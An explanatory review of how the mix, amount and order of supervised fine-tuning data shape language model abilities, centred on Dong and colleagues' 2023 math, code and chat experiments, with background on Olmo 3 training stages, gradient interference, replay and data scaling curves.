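# How the mix, amount and order of fine-tuning data shape what a language model can do

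## Fine-tuning, data mixes and how abilities are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers first train it on trillions of tokens of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it answers questions, writes working code or follows instructions. The choice of examples matters because every ability depends on the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An update that helps with algebra also slightly changes how the model writes Python.

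Fine-tuning data usually come in *domains*, each tied to one ability, such as mathematics, code or general chat. The *data mix* is the set of domains a developer trains on together, and a domain's *share* is the fraction of examples that come from it. Dong and colleagues tested a mix of mathematics, code and chat in 2023.

### The stages and their data

The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, which makes it a good case to follow from start to finish. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes *pretraining* on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, with some code and academic PDFs. In this stage, the model learns only to predict the next token in these documents.

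Next comes *midtraining*, which has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and defines the stage as intermediate in size between pretraining and what follows. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adds that the data are more specialised than pretraining data but still include some of them. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens: about 19% mathematics, 20% code, 14% question-and-answer text, 8% written-out reasoning, 6% instructions with responses, and the rest web pages and PDFs. Midtraining raised the 7B model's combined score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9.

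NVIDIA used midtraining more narrowly, to prepare models to work as coding agents that read files, run commands and edit programs over many turns. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a blend of 41% proposed code changes with the discussion around them, 20% whole code repositories, 20% pretraining data, 10% recorded agent sessions and some smaller sources. In an early run, midtraining on 100 billion tokens of this blend raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by 3.8 points after every model received the same fine-tuning. Without the agent sessions the gain was only 0.8 points, so a tenth of the data accounted for most of the improvement, at least on that test.

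*Post-training* covers all training after pretraining, usually supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, though developers tend to count midtraining as part of building the base model. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 2.27 million such examples for the 7B reasoning model: roughly 38% mathematics, 30% code, 20% chat and precise instruction following, and about 4% each for science, safety and multilingual data. Other models wrote the responses, which are *long chains of thought* that contain extended written reasoning before the answer. These percentages are shares of examples, while the midtraining percentages are shares of tokens, and the two can differ a good deal when one domain has much longer responses than another.

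*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, scored by a reward, so the dataset needs only prompts and a way to grade the responses. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts. A program compares mathematical answers with a reference, runs test cases on code, and checks instruction-following responses against each constraint in the prompt. A second language model grades chat responses. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar drop in dataset size, from about 2.9 million SFT examples to 29,800 prompts for instruction-following RL.

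Between SFT and RL, the Olmo team also ran preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, on 200,000 pairs. The 32B model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 after SFT to 70.7 after preference tuning and 78.1 after the longest RL run. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 33.1 after SFT to 37.0 after preference tuning, but fell to 30.9 after the same RL run.

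### The SFT loss and a single update

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model does, and this number is the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a given response of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the SFT loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\right)$$

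Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token $y_t$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. A token adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gives it probability 0.5, 0.11 at probability 0.9, and 0 at probability 1.

Pretraining uses the same sum. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the two objectives differ only in that pretraining scores a whole document, while SFT scores the response, given the prompt. In practice, developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Singhal and colleagues similarly mask tool output in agent sessions, so that the agent learns to issue commands and not to make up the results.

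In each update, the training program runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. It then moves the weights a short distance, set by the learning rate, in the direction opposite to the gradient. This makes the tokens of the given responses slightly more probable in their contexts. The loss doesn't measure whether a response is correct, so flawed and sound solutions change the weights by the same formula, and the loss is no lower if the model would have reached the answer by another route.

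RL changes two things in that recipe. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, set the expected gradients side by side:

$$g_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{expert}}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad g_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In SFT the response $y$ comes from the dataset (the "expert"), while in RL the model $\pi_\theta$ generates it and the update is weighted by the advantage $A$. In the common version of RL, $A$ measures how far the response's reward is above or below the average for the model's responses to the same prompt. RL thus makes the model's better responses more likely and its worse ones less likely.

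### What a step on one domain does to another

Suppose a developer takes one step on domain $j$, say code, and wants to know what happens to domain $i$, say mathematics. Let $w$ be the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $g_i$ and $g_j$ the gradients of the two losses. The step is

$$w' = w - \eta\, g_j$$

For a small enough move, a smooth function changes by its slope times the move (the first-order Taylor expansion), so

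$$L_i(w') \approx L_i(w) + g_i \cdot (w' - w)$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives the rule:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

When a model takes a small gradient step on other data, its loss on mathematics changes by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients of the two losses. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, derive this approximation for easy and hard examples of one task, and *Recon* (2023) derives it for separate tasks, with a remainder that shrinks faster than the step size.

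Suppose a model has only two weights, with loss gradients $g_j = (2, 1)$ for code and $g_i = (1, -3)$ for mathematics, and a learning rate of 0.1. The dot product is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-3) = -1$, so a step on code raises the mathematics loss by about 0.1. It also lowers the code loss by about $0.1 \times (4 + 1) = 0.5$. Lowering the first weight reduces both losses. Lowering the second reduces the code loss but raises the mathematics loss, which has the steeper slope in that weight.

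If the training data is half mathematics and half code, the average gradient is $(1.5, -1)$, and a step along it lowers the mathematics loss by 0.45 and the code loss by 0.2. Code improves less than it would alone, but both domains improve even though their gradients conflict. This is the basic argument for training on a mix.

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, named the two cases by the sign of the dot product between two examples: *transfer* when it is positive, *interference* when it is negative. Applied to whole abilities, transfer is an improvement in one ability caused by training on data for another, and interference is a decline. The dot product is symmetric, so a step on mathematics would also raise the code loss by 0.1. Its size, though, depends on how steep each loss is. Ding and Ye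 therefore divide by what a step on the target domain itself would achieve:

$$\text{Re}(i,j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_i \cdot g_i}$$

In the example, the ratio is $-1/10$ for the effect of code on mathematics and $-1/5$ for the effect of mathematics on code. Code therefore loses more than mathematics does, relative to what each could gain from its own data.

The rule has three limits that affect how to interpret experiments. It covers one small step, but gradients change over the thousands of steps in a run. Most runs use the optimizer Adam, which rescales each weight's update. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. In the example, that would raise the mathematics loss by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Finally, the rule predicts loss, while developers care about test scores.

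Evidence on how often gradients conflict is mixed. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale language model training, where task gradients are mostly aligned or nearly perpendicular. But it counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the overall gradient, and by that definition the example above contains none. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counts conflicts between pairs of tasks and finds that whether they occur correlates poorly with final performance. Zhu and colleagues instead measured the effect of a whole training run. When they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model by SFT on mathematics alone, its mathematics score rose from 82.0 to 84.4, but its score on logic puzzles fell from 31.0 to 15.0. Such a loss over a whole run is a different quantity from gradient conflict at a single step, and only the loss can be seen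 in the finished model.

### Forgetting, replay and the update budget

*Forgetting* is the loss, during a later training stage, of an ability gained earlier. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 models on long documents after midtraining, the 7B model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4. The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes some earlier data into the later stage. The score fell even though two thirds of the tokens in the long-document stage were replay from midtraining. The team chose this high share because, in an early experiment, scores on a set of general tests dropped by 2.5 points with 66% long documents and by 0.8 with 34%.

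An *epoch* is one pass through the dataset. The *update budget* is the total number of gradient updates in a run. With one example per update, a run that sees 51,200 examples once and a run that sees 3,200 examples 16 times both use 51,200 updates. Comparisons of dataset size mean little unless the budget stays fixed, because otherwise the larger dataset also gets more training.

Some developers avoid the competition between domains by training a separate *specialist* model for each, then transferring its ability to a general model. One way to transfer it is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of the student's own responses.

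### The benchmarks and their noise

Nine tests recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 grade-school word problems | Final number must match |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems at high-school level | Final answer must match |
| AIME | 30 hard competition problems a year, with answers from 0 to 999 | Final number must match |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description | Unit tests |
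| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, sorted by release date | Test cases |
| IFEval | About 540 prompts with checkable constraints, such as a word limit | A program checks each constraint |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Chosen option must match |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | A language model grades from 1 to 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from Python software projects | The project's tests, after the model's fix |

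AIME scores need particular caution because the exam has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. A model with an even chance on every question would have a standard error of about 9 points on a single attempt. Ettinger and colleagues average 32 attempts per question, which removes most of the random variation in the model's answers but none of the variation due to which 30 problems are on the exam. They also reran their tests three times on each of 14 models. The typical standard deviation was 0.25 points on MATH, 0.5 on AIME 2024, 0.9 on IFEval and 1.5 on GPQA, so a one-point gain on GPQA is well within the noise.

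Answer format can change scores much more than that. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B with the budget of 51,200 updates just described. It scored 13% on GPQA after one pass over 51,200 examples and 40% after 16 passes over 3,200 examples. Nearly all of the gain came from learning to stop and give an answer, which is useful but isn't an improvement in scientific reasoning. The model trained on 51,200 examples finished only 31% of its responses before hitting the length limit, while the one trained on 3,200 finished 99%. Among finished responses, they were right 43% and 41% of the time, respectively.

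Many graders search a response for the final answer in an expected form, such as inside a box, and may mark a correct answer wrong if it appears in another form. On SWE-bench Verified, the score also depends on the harness, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, so scores from different harnesses are hard to compare. Training data can also be modeled on a particular test. For Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 in the MATH training set. In a short trial run, these data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9. The gain on GSM8K, a different test, is some evidence that the model learned more than the style of MATH problems.

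## A 2023 experiment with math, code and chat data

The effect of a single gradient step is a poor predictor of the result of a whole fine-tuning run, which depends on the amount of data, the proportions of the mix and the order of training. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these factors by varying them one at a time.

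The experiment fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had pretrained but not post-trained, in sizes of 7, 13 and 33 billion weights. The math data were GSM8K RFT, which has 110,142 worked solutions to about 7,500 grade-school problems, or roughly 15 per problem. The code data were Code Alpaca, which has 20,022 programming tasks with machine-written answers. The chat data were 86,060 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of exchanges between users and ChatGPT or other chatbots. The models were tested on GSM8K for math, HumanEval for code and MT-Bench for chat.

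The team also trained on random subsets containing 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of each dataset. The smallest subsets had 430 mathematics, 78 code and 336 chat examples. Every run lasted three epochs, so models trained on smaller datasets also received fewer updates.

### How each ability grows with its own data

The first runs used one domain at a time. The 7B model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.00 with 336 conversations to 5.11 with 1,344, and the next 64-fold increase in data added only 0.77. In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in 2024, Dong and colleagues describe this as a plateau after roughly a thousand samples. That agrees with LIMA, a 2023 project that fine-tuned a strong base model for chat on only 1,000 examples. The description slightly overstates how early the 7B model leveled off, since it was still improving at 5,378 conversations (5.61) and 21,515 (5.85).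 It fits the 33B model better, which scored 2.30 with 336 conversations, 5.99 with 1,344 and 6.63 with all of them.

Mathematics kept improving for longer than chat as the data grew. Each fourfold increase in data raised the 7B model's GSM8K score by between 6 and 13 points, from 12.70 with 430 solutions to 49.10 with the full set. The 33B model gained much less at the top of the range, rising from 54.60 with 6,883 solutions to 57.91 with sixteen times as many. So the sharp contrast between chat and mathematics in the 7B model is rather weak in the 33B model.

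Code scores showed no clear trend in the smaller models as the training data grew. The 7B model scored 12.19 on HumanEval with 1,251 examples, 11.58 with 5,005 (a difference of one problem) and 18.40 with 20,022. The 33B model improved with each increase in data, from 14.02 to 26.82. Dong and colleagues suggest that Code Alpaca's tasks differ from HumanEval's, and that only the larger model could transfer what the two have in common.

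### Mixing helps when data are scarce

Next they trained on all three domains together, taking the same fraction of each, and compared the result with the single-domain runs. These are the 7B model's scores, with the single-domain score first and the mixed score second:

| Fraction of each dataset | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.10 / 47.53 | 18.40 / 14.63 | 5.88 / 5.76 |
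| 1/4 | 43.37 / 41.98 | 11.58 / 9.14 | 5.85 / 5.48 |
| 1/16 | 35.90 / 32.97 | 12.19 / 9.16 | 5.61 / 5.22 |
| 1/64 | 22.71 / 25.77 | 9.14 / 14.63 | 5.11 / 5.27 |
| 1/256 | 12.70 / 14.78 | 5.48 / 11.37 | 4.00 / 4.11 |

Mixing the math, code and chat data hurt all three abilities when models trained on 1/16 or more of the data, and helped all three at 1/64 or less. At the smallest size, 1/256, math and chat scores improved more in larger models. The 33B model's GSM8K score rose from 29.21 to 36.54 and its MT-Bench score from 2.30 to 4.58. With the full data, mixing cut its HumanEval score from 26.82 to 18.9.

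The gain at small sizes may be due to the mixed run's extra training steps. At 1/256, the code-only run had 78 examples and the mixed run had 844, so with three epochs each, the mixed run made roughly ten times as many updates. (Dong and colleagues give the batch size as 16 in one place and 128 in another. At 128, the code-only run made about three updates.) A base model that has barely begun to learn how to answer a request may benefit from almost any further training. The 7B model scored 10.42 on HumanEval after training on ShareGPT alone, against 11.37 for the 1/256 mix. A comparison with the same number of updates in both runs would have shown how much of the gain came from the other domains' content.

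The appendix repeats the comparison on the 7B model with three other abilities: answering factual questions, finding names in text, and translating. On factual questions, mixing lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) from 33.51 to 32.10 with all the data, but raised it from 13.63 to 21.36 with an eighth of it. These datasets have only a few thousand examples each, so a developer can't assume that mixing stops helping at the same size on other data.

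### The code and mathematics inside the chat data

ShareGPT includes conversations about code and math, which makes the domains harder to compare. To check how much this mattered, the team tagged every conversation automatically and removed those with code or math tags, leaving about 63,000 of the 86,000.

Most of the interference disappeared. With the full data, the mix scored 49.05 on GSM8K, 17.68 on HumanEval and 5.80 on MT-Bench, close to the 7B model's single-domain scores of 49.10, 18.40 and 5.88. Removing 23,000 conversations didn't lower the chat score, even though MT-Bench includes questions on coding and mathematics. Mixing still helped mathematics when data was scarce. At 1/64 of the data, the filtered mix scored 25.62 on GSM8K, compared with 22.71 for mathematics alone. Dong and colleagues conclude that the variety of the other conversations produced this gain, but the difference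 in update budget could equally explain it.

The more informative result, at full size, suggests that much of the harm came from combining two sources of code and mathematics with different formats, and much less from chat as such. A model that learns to answer similar requests in two styles receives conflicting updates, even though both styles may be good. The team found further support for this by plotting the 13B model's internal representations of 100 sampled queries in two dimensions. The mathematics queries formed a fairly separate group, while the code and chat queries overlapped. A plot of this kind can show similarity but not interference, so the filtering experiment is the stronger evidence.

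### Amount matters more than share

When full datasets interfere with each other, the cause could be the number of examples from other domains or their share of the mix. Dong and colleagues treated code and mathematics together as specialised data and chat as general data. Using the 7B model, they kept the amount of one type fixed while reducing the other.

The researchers kept all the code and math data and cut the chat data from 86,060 conversations to 336. Scores stayed between 47.23 and 48.52 on GSM8K, a math benchmark, and between 14.63 and 16.46 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, but fell from 5.76 to 4.69 on MT-Bench, which tests chat. They then kept all the chat data and cut the code and math data to 1/256 of its original size. MT-Bench stayed between 5.76 and 5.84, while GSM8K dropped from 47.53 to 16.52.

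The third experiment kept only 1,344 conversations, or 1/64 of the chat data. The 7B model scored between 5.07 and 5.17 on MT-Bench whether those conversations were mixed with 508 specialised examples or 130,164. It had scored 5.11 when trained on the same number of conversations alone.

The results for math were much the same. A model fine-tuned on a mix with 430 worked solutions and the full chat data scored 16.52 on GSM8K. With the same number of solutions but only 1,344 conversations, the score was 18.27. The solutions made up 0.5% of the examples in the first mix and 23% in the second. This 46-fold increase in share raised the score by less than two points, while increasing the number of solutions to 110,142 raised it by about 30 points.

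Code is the exception, as its scores didn't closely track the number of code examples. In one check, the team compared mixes with the same number of examples from each domain to mixes with the same fraction of each dataset. At the 1/64 size, the number of code examples rose from 312 to 1,720 between the two mixes, but the HumanEval score fell from 14.63 to 13.54. The team attributes the erratic results to the code in ShareGPT. The small test set and the mismatch between Code Alpaca and HumanEval probably contributed too.

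This finding is harder to apply for a developer who can run only a fixed number of training updates. Dong and colleagues let the total amount of data grow, so adding chat data never reduced the amount of mathematics data. For that developer, a larger share of chat data means fewer updates on mathematics, so the share matters because it determines how much mathematics data the model trains on.

### Training order and forgetting

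Finally, the researchers tested when to train on each domain. *Full mixing* trains on everything at once. *Sequential training* goes through code, then mathematics, then chat. *Mixed sequential training* trains on code and mathematics together, then chat. The researchers put chat last because they considered it the most important ability for a general assistant.

They also tried all six orders of the three domains on the 7B model:

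| Order | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mathematics, chat | 31.39 | 15.85 | 5.72 |
| Mathematics, code, chat | 29.71 | 15.85 | 5.65 |
| Code, chat, mathematics | 48.21 | 9.75 | 4.70 |
| Chat, code, mathematics | 48.21 | 7.90 | 4.59 |
| Chat, mathematics, code | 37.60 | 15.85 | 3.79 |
| Mathematics, chat, code | 26.45 | 16.46 | 3.68 |

The domain trained last always did well, while scores in the others fell. Mathematics scored 48.21 when it was trained last, nearly as high as when the model was trained on mathematics alone, but only around 30 when chat came last. Chat fell below 4 when code came last. Code held up unusually well when chat came last, scoring 15.85, which fits the observation that ShareGPT, the chat data, also contains code.

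### Dual-stage mixed fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues then used these results to design a training schedule called dual-stage mixed fine-tuning (DMT). The model first trains on all the specialised data, because specialised abilities need many examples. It then trains on the chat data, because it does best on what it learns last. This second stage also includes a little specialised data, which limits forgetting without hurting chat.

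In the first stage, the model trains on all 130,164 code and mathematics examples. In the second, it continues training on all 86,060 conversations together with a randomly chosen fraction $k$ of the code and mathematics examples. The main results use $k = 1/256$, which the appendix lists as 430 mathematics solutions and 78 code examples. These 508 examples are about one in 170 of the second-stage examples.

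These are the scores at all three model sizes:

| Test and model | Full mixing | Sequential | Mixed sequential | Dual-stage, $k = 1/256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 47.53 | 31.39 | 32.60 | 41.92 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 50.94 | 39.12 | 40.48 | 46.47 |
| GSM8K, 33B | 56.69 | 47.27 | 44.24 | 56.36 |
| HumanEval, 7B | 14.63 | 15.85 | 15.24 | 17.68 |
| HumanEval, 13B | 19.50 | 20.12 | 18.30 | 19.50 |
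| HumanEval, 33B | 18.9 | 24.80 | 24.4 | 25.00 |
| MT-Bench, 7B | 5.76 | 5.72 | 6.02 | 6.08 |
| MT-Bench, 13B | 5.73 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 6.03 |
| MT-Bench, 33B | 6.07 | 6.73 | 6.43 | 6.73 |

The last two columns differ only in the 508 replayed examples. Adding them raised the GSM8K score by 9.3 points at 7B, 6.0 at 13B and 12.1 at 33B, and the chat score didn't fall at any size.

Replay on this scale can't be teaching the model mathematics from scratch. The 7B model scored only 16.52 on GSM8K when it trained on just the second stage's data, including the replayed examples. It scored 32.60 with the first stage but no replay, and 41.92 with both. The replayed examples seem to preserve an ability that the chat data would otherwise erode. One plausible reason is that the loss is steep where a model gives low probability to the correct tokens, so each replayed solution produces a larger correction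 as the model starts to forget.

Full mixing still beats the dual-stage schedule (DMT) on mathematics at all three sizes. It leads by 5.6 points at 7B and 4.5 at 13B, but by only 0.3 at 33B, which is four or five problems out of 1,319. DMT does better on chat at every size and on code at 7B and 33B. Based on these results, a developer who cares mostly about mathematics has no reason to prefer DMT, at least with a small model.

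Increasing the fraction $k$ from 1/256 to 1/4 raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 41.92 to 48.37, slightly above its score with full mixing, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.08 to 5.69. Its HumanEval score also fell, from 17.68 to 13.41, even though the model replayed 64 times as much code. Dong and colleagues present $k$ as a setting to tune for each purpose, and 1/256 is the value that favoured chat.

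### How far the results can be trusted

Some of the differences are large, and others could be noise. On HumanEval, a model that solves about one problem in six has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the gap between 15.24 and 17.68 at 7B (four problems) is weak evidence of a real difference. The 9.3-point gap on GSM8K is several standard errors wide. MT-Bench scores fluctuate between runs, so the paper's scores are averages of three runs.

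The researchers repeated only the dual-stage runs, using three random choices of the replayed examples. The 7B model scored 41.92, 41.31 and 42.03 on GSM8K, and between 6.02 and 6.13 on MT-Bench. This shows that the choice of 508 examples matters little. Full mixing and sequential training were each run only once, so we can't tell how much their scores would vary. Replay's apparent gain of 0.06 on MT-Bench at 7B is about half the spread between the three repeats.

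Another weakness is the choice of $k$. The researchers compared values on the same three benchmarks they used to report the results, so chance contributed to the winning value's scores. The best chat score at 7B also came at the smallest non-zero fraction they tried, so a smaller one might have done as well. In *VersaTune*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the related criticism that the mixing ratios rely heavily on trial and error.

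The code scores for the 13B model are also inconsistent. In the main results, the model scores 17.1 after training on code alone and 19.50 after full mixing, but an appendix gives 18.4 and 17.10, a drop instead of a gain. Mixing also lowers the code scores of the 7B and 33B models, but the 13B code scores are too inconsistent to use as evidence.

The main conclusions rest on one benchmark per ability, and the mathematics test closely resembles the mathematics training data. The authors also tested the 7B model on MATH and on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The dual-stage and fully mixed models both scored 3.6% on MATH, and the dual-stage model scored slightly higher on MBPP, 19.8 to 19.4. On MATH, 3.6% is 18 of 500 problems, and even the model trained only on mathematics solved just 22, so the test was far too hard for these models to reveal much about the strategies.

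The models and data are also far from current practice. LLaMA 33B never solved more than 27% of HumanEval in these experiments, while Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, a model of similar size, solved 86.6%. The mathematics data are worked solutions to grade-school problems, whereas recent SFT sets such as Olmo 3's consist mainly of long chains of thought. A response of thousands of tokens contributes far more to training than a short one, so the number of examples is a much cruder measure of the amount of such data. It is an open question whether 508 examples would preserve an ability to reason at length.

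### Tests on newer models

Later work has tested parts of the 2023 findings on newer models, though usually with different data. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on one domain at a time, with 10,000 examples per epoch, and tested them on the other domains after each epoch. After one epoch on code, scores in medicine and science were up by 7% and 9%, while those in law, finance and general knowledge were down. After four epochs, all five were down by 3% to 26%. The crossover in the mixing experiment would suggest that interference grows with training, although Lu and colleagues increased the number of epochs, not the number of distinct examples.

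*Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) also found forgetting. Llama 2 7B lost nearly all of its mathematical performance when it was trained on mathematics and then on law. The paper also compared replay with a method that stores no old examples and instead periodically averages the model's weights with those from before the current task. On Qwen3 14B, across four text-classification tasks in sequence, averaging reached a mean final accuracy of 79.9%, against 78.6% for replay. On the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, with full fine-tuning and about 10% of tokens used for replay, far more than one example in 170, replay scored 78.8%, averaging 78.4%, and the two together 79.8%. Replay therefore still works on newer models, but weight averaging gave similar results.

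Others have adopted the two-stage schedule without testing it against the alternatives. *Doctor Sun* (2025), which describes a medical model built on Llama 3.1 8B, uses about 300,000 medical examples in the first stage and 250,000 examples in the second. Of those in the second stage, 50,000 (20%) are medical, about a hundred times the 508 specialised examples DMT uses at that stage.

Transfer between code and mathematics seems to depend on the starting model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on the same balanced set of 1,706 code examples and averaged the results over three seeds. Qwen3 4B gained 1.4 points on mathematics and lost 6.5 on code. Gemma 2 9B lost 3.0 on mathematics and gained 0.5 on code, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse at both. In the 2023 experiment, LLaMA 7B reached its highest HumanEval score, 18.40, after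 training on the full Code Alpaca set alone. That model had only been pretrained, whereas the six newer ones had already been post-trained and had more skill to lose from a small dataset of plain solutions.

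## How much data an ability needs

Chat needed far less data than mathematics in the 2023 experiment. This fits a broader claim in *LIMA* (2023), which reported that 1,000 carefully curated examples made a strong pretrained model competitive on a wide range of prompts. The model was a LLaMA with 65 billion weights (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), and the dataset was less than 1/2,000 the size of Olmo 3 7B's.

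The theory behind this result, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, no ability should need much fine-tuning data. The LIMA paper acknowledges that such good examples take a lot of effort to write, and that its model was less robust than commercial ones. An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak response.

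The hypothesis is hard to test because it is loosely defined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that some supporters mean that a few examples are enough, and others that changing a few weights or writing a good prompt is enough. Only the claim about examples concerns the amount of data, and researchers can test it by adding examples until scores stop rising.

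### General examples against task examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 100 examples and up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores on all four kept rising with more data, though less regularly for instruction following.

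Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. Part of this gap may come from format, because the model trained on GSM8K also learned to lay out answers as the benchmark expects. On the multi-fact questions, the corresponding scores were 21% and 36%.

Then they had GPT-4o pick the better of the two models' answers, using LIMA's own judging prompt. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o picked the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24% of the time. So a judge that rewards a helpful, chatty style can pick a model that gets most of the answers wrong. LIMA's evidence came largely from comparisons of this kind, so it is weak evidence about any ability other than chat.

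Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes dropped quickly with 100 examples and then barely changed, while reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full 7,500 mathematics examples. This suggests the hypothesis is about right for style and wrong for mathematics. They also cite a correlation between reasoning mistakes and total mistakes ($r^2 = 0.98$), but this adds little evidence because formatting mistakes correlate with the total almost as well (0.93).

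### What a doubling buys

Raghavendra and colleagues fit their curves with a power law, where $P$ is the score on a task and $D$ the number of examples:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 4, each doubling would raise the score by 19%, for example from 20 to 23.8.

A formula like this can only hold over a limited range, because no score can exceed 100%. Dong and colleagues' 7B model rose from 12.70% to 49.10% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, as the data grew 256-fold. That corresponds to $b \approx 4.1$, or an average factor of 1.40 for every fourfold increase. But the first fourfold increase multiplied the score by 1.79 and the last by only 1.13, so a curve fitted to the small datasets would have predicted scores that were far too high for the large ones.

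A formula for the loss avoids this problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarization, with up to 20 million examples, and found that the loss follows

$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $E$ is a floor that more data can't lower, and $A$ and $\beta$ depend on the task and the training method. Doubling the data multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by $2^{-\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$, a doubling removes about 7% of that part, and halving that part takes 1,024 times as much data.

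Adding the model's size $X$ gives

$$L(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Since the two terms multiply, doubling the data removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor at every model size. This form predicted held-out runs slightly better than one that adds them. The exponent $\beta$ was usually much higher when training changed all the weights than when it changed only a small set of added ones, as in LoRA, so full fine-tuning gains more from extra data.

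O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern on commercial tasks. They used LoRA to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, making one pass over 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples. Tripling the data cut the loss on held-out examples by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task, and these reductions differed little between model sizes. If the loss followed a power law with no floor, each doubling of the data would cut it by about 13% and 5%, respectively.

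### Two recent curves

A lower loss doesn't always mean more solved problems, so curves of task scores are more useful to a developer. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to repair software by imitating recorded sessions of stronger models. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% before this training to 57.8% with 60,000 training samples. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points, but the curve flattened after 48,000 samples. The model also came to need fewer turns per problem, about 94 instead of 115.

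The 60,000 samples may include repeats. The team's inventory lists 12,567 sessions kept for SFT, and training ran for five epochs, which makes 62,835 sessions counting repeats. If the curve counts them the same way, it may have flattened after 48,000 because the model had little left to learn from a fourth or fifth pass. The flattening would then be weak evidence about whether more distinct sessions would help.

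The other curve is for learning from context, which means answering questions that depend on rules or facts in a long document supplied with the prompt. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, made 9,625 training examples from public documents, rewriting names and numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on random subsets and tested it on the 1,899 tasks in CL-bench, where a response gets credit only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. The model scored 13.7 before this training, 20.2 with 1,000 examples and 22.8 with all 9,625.

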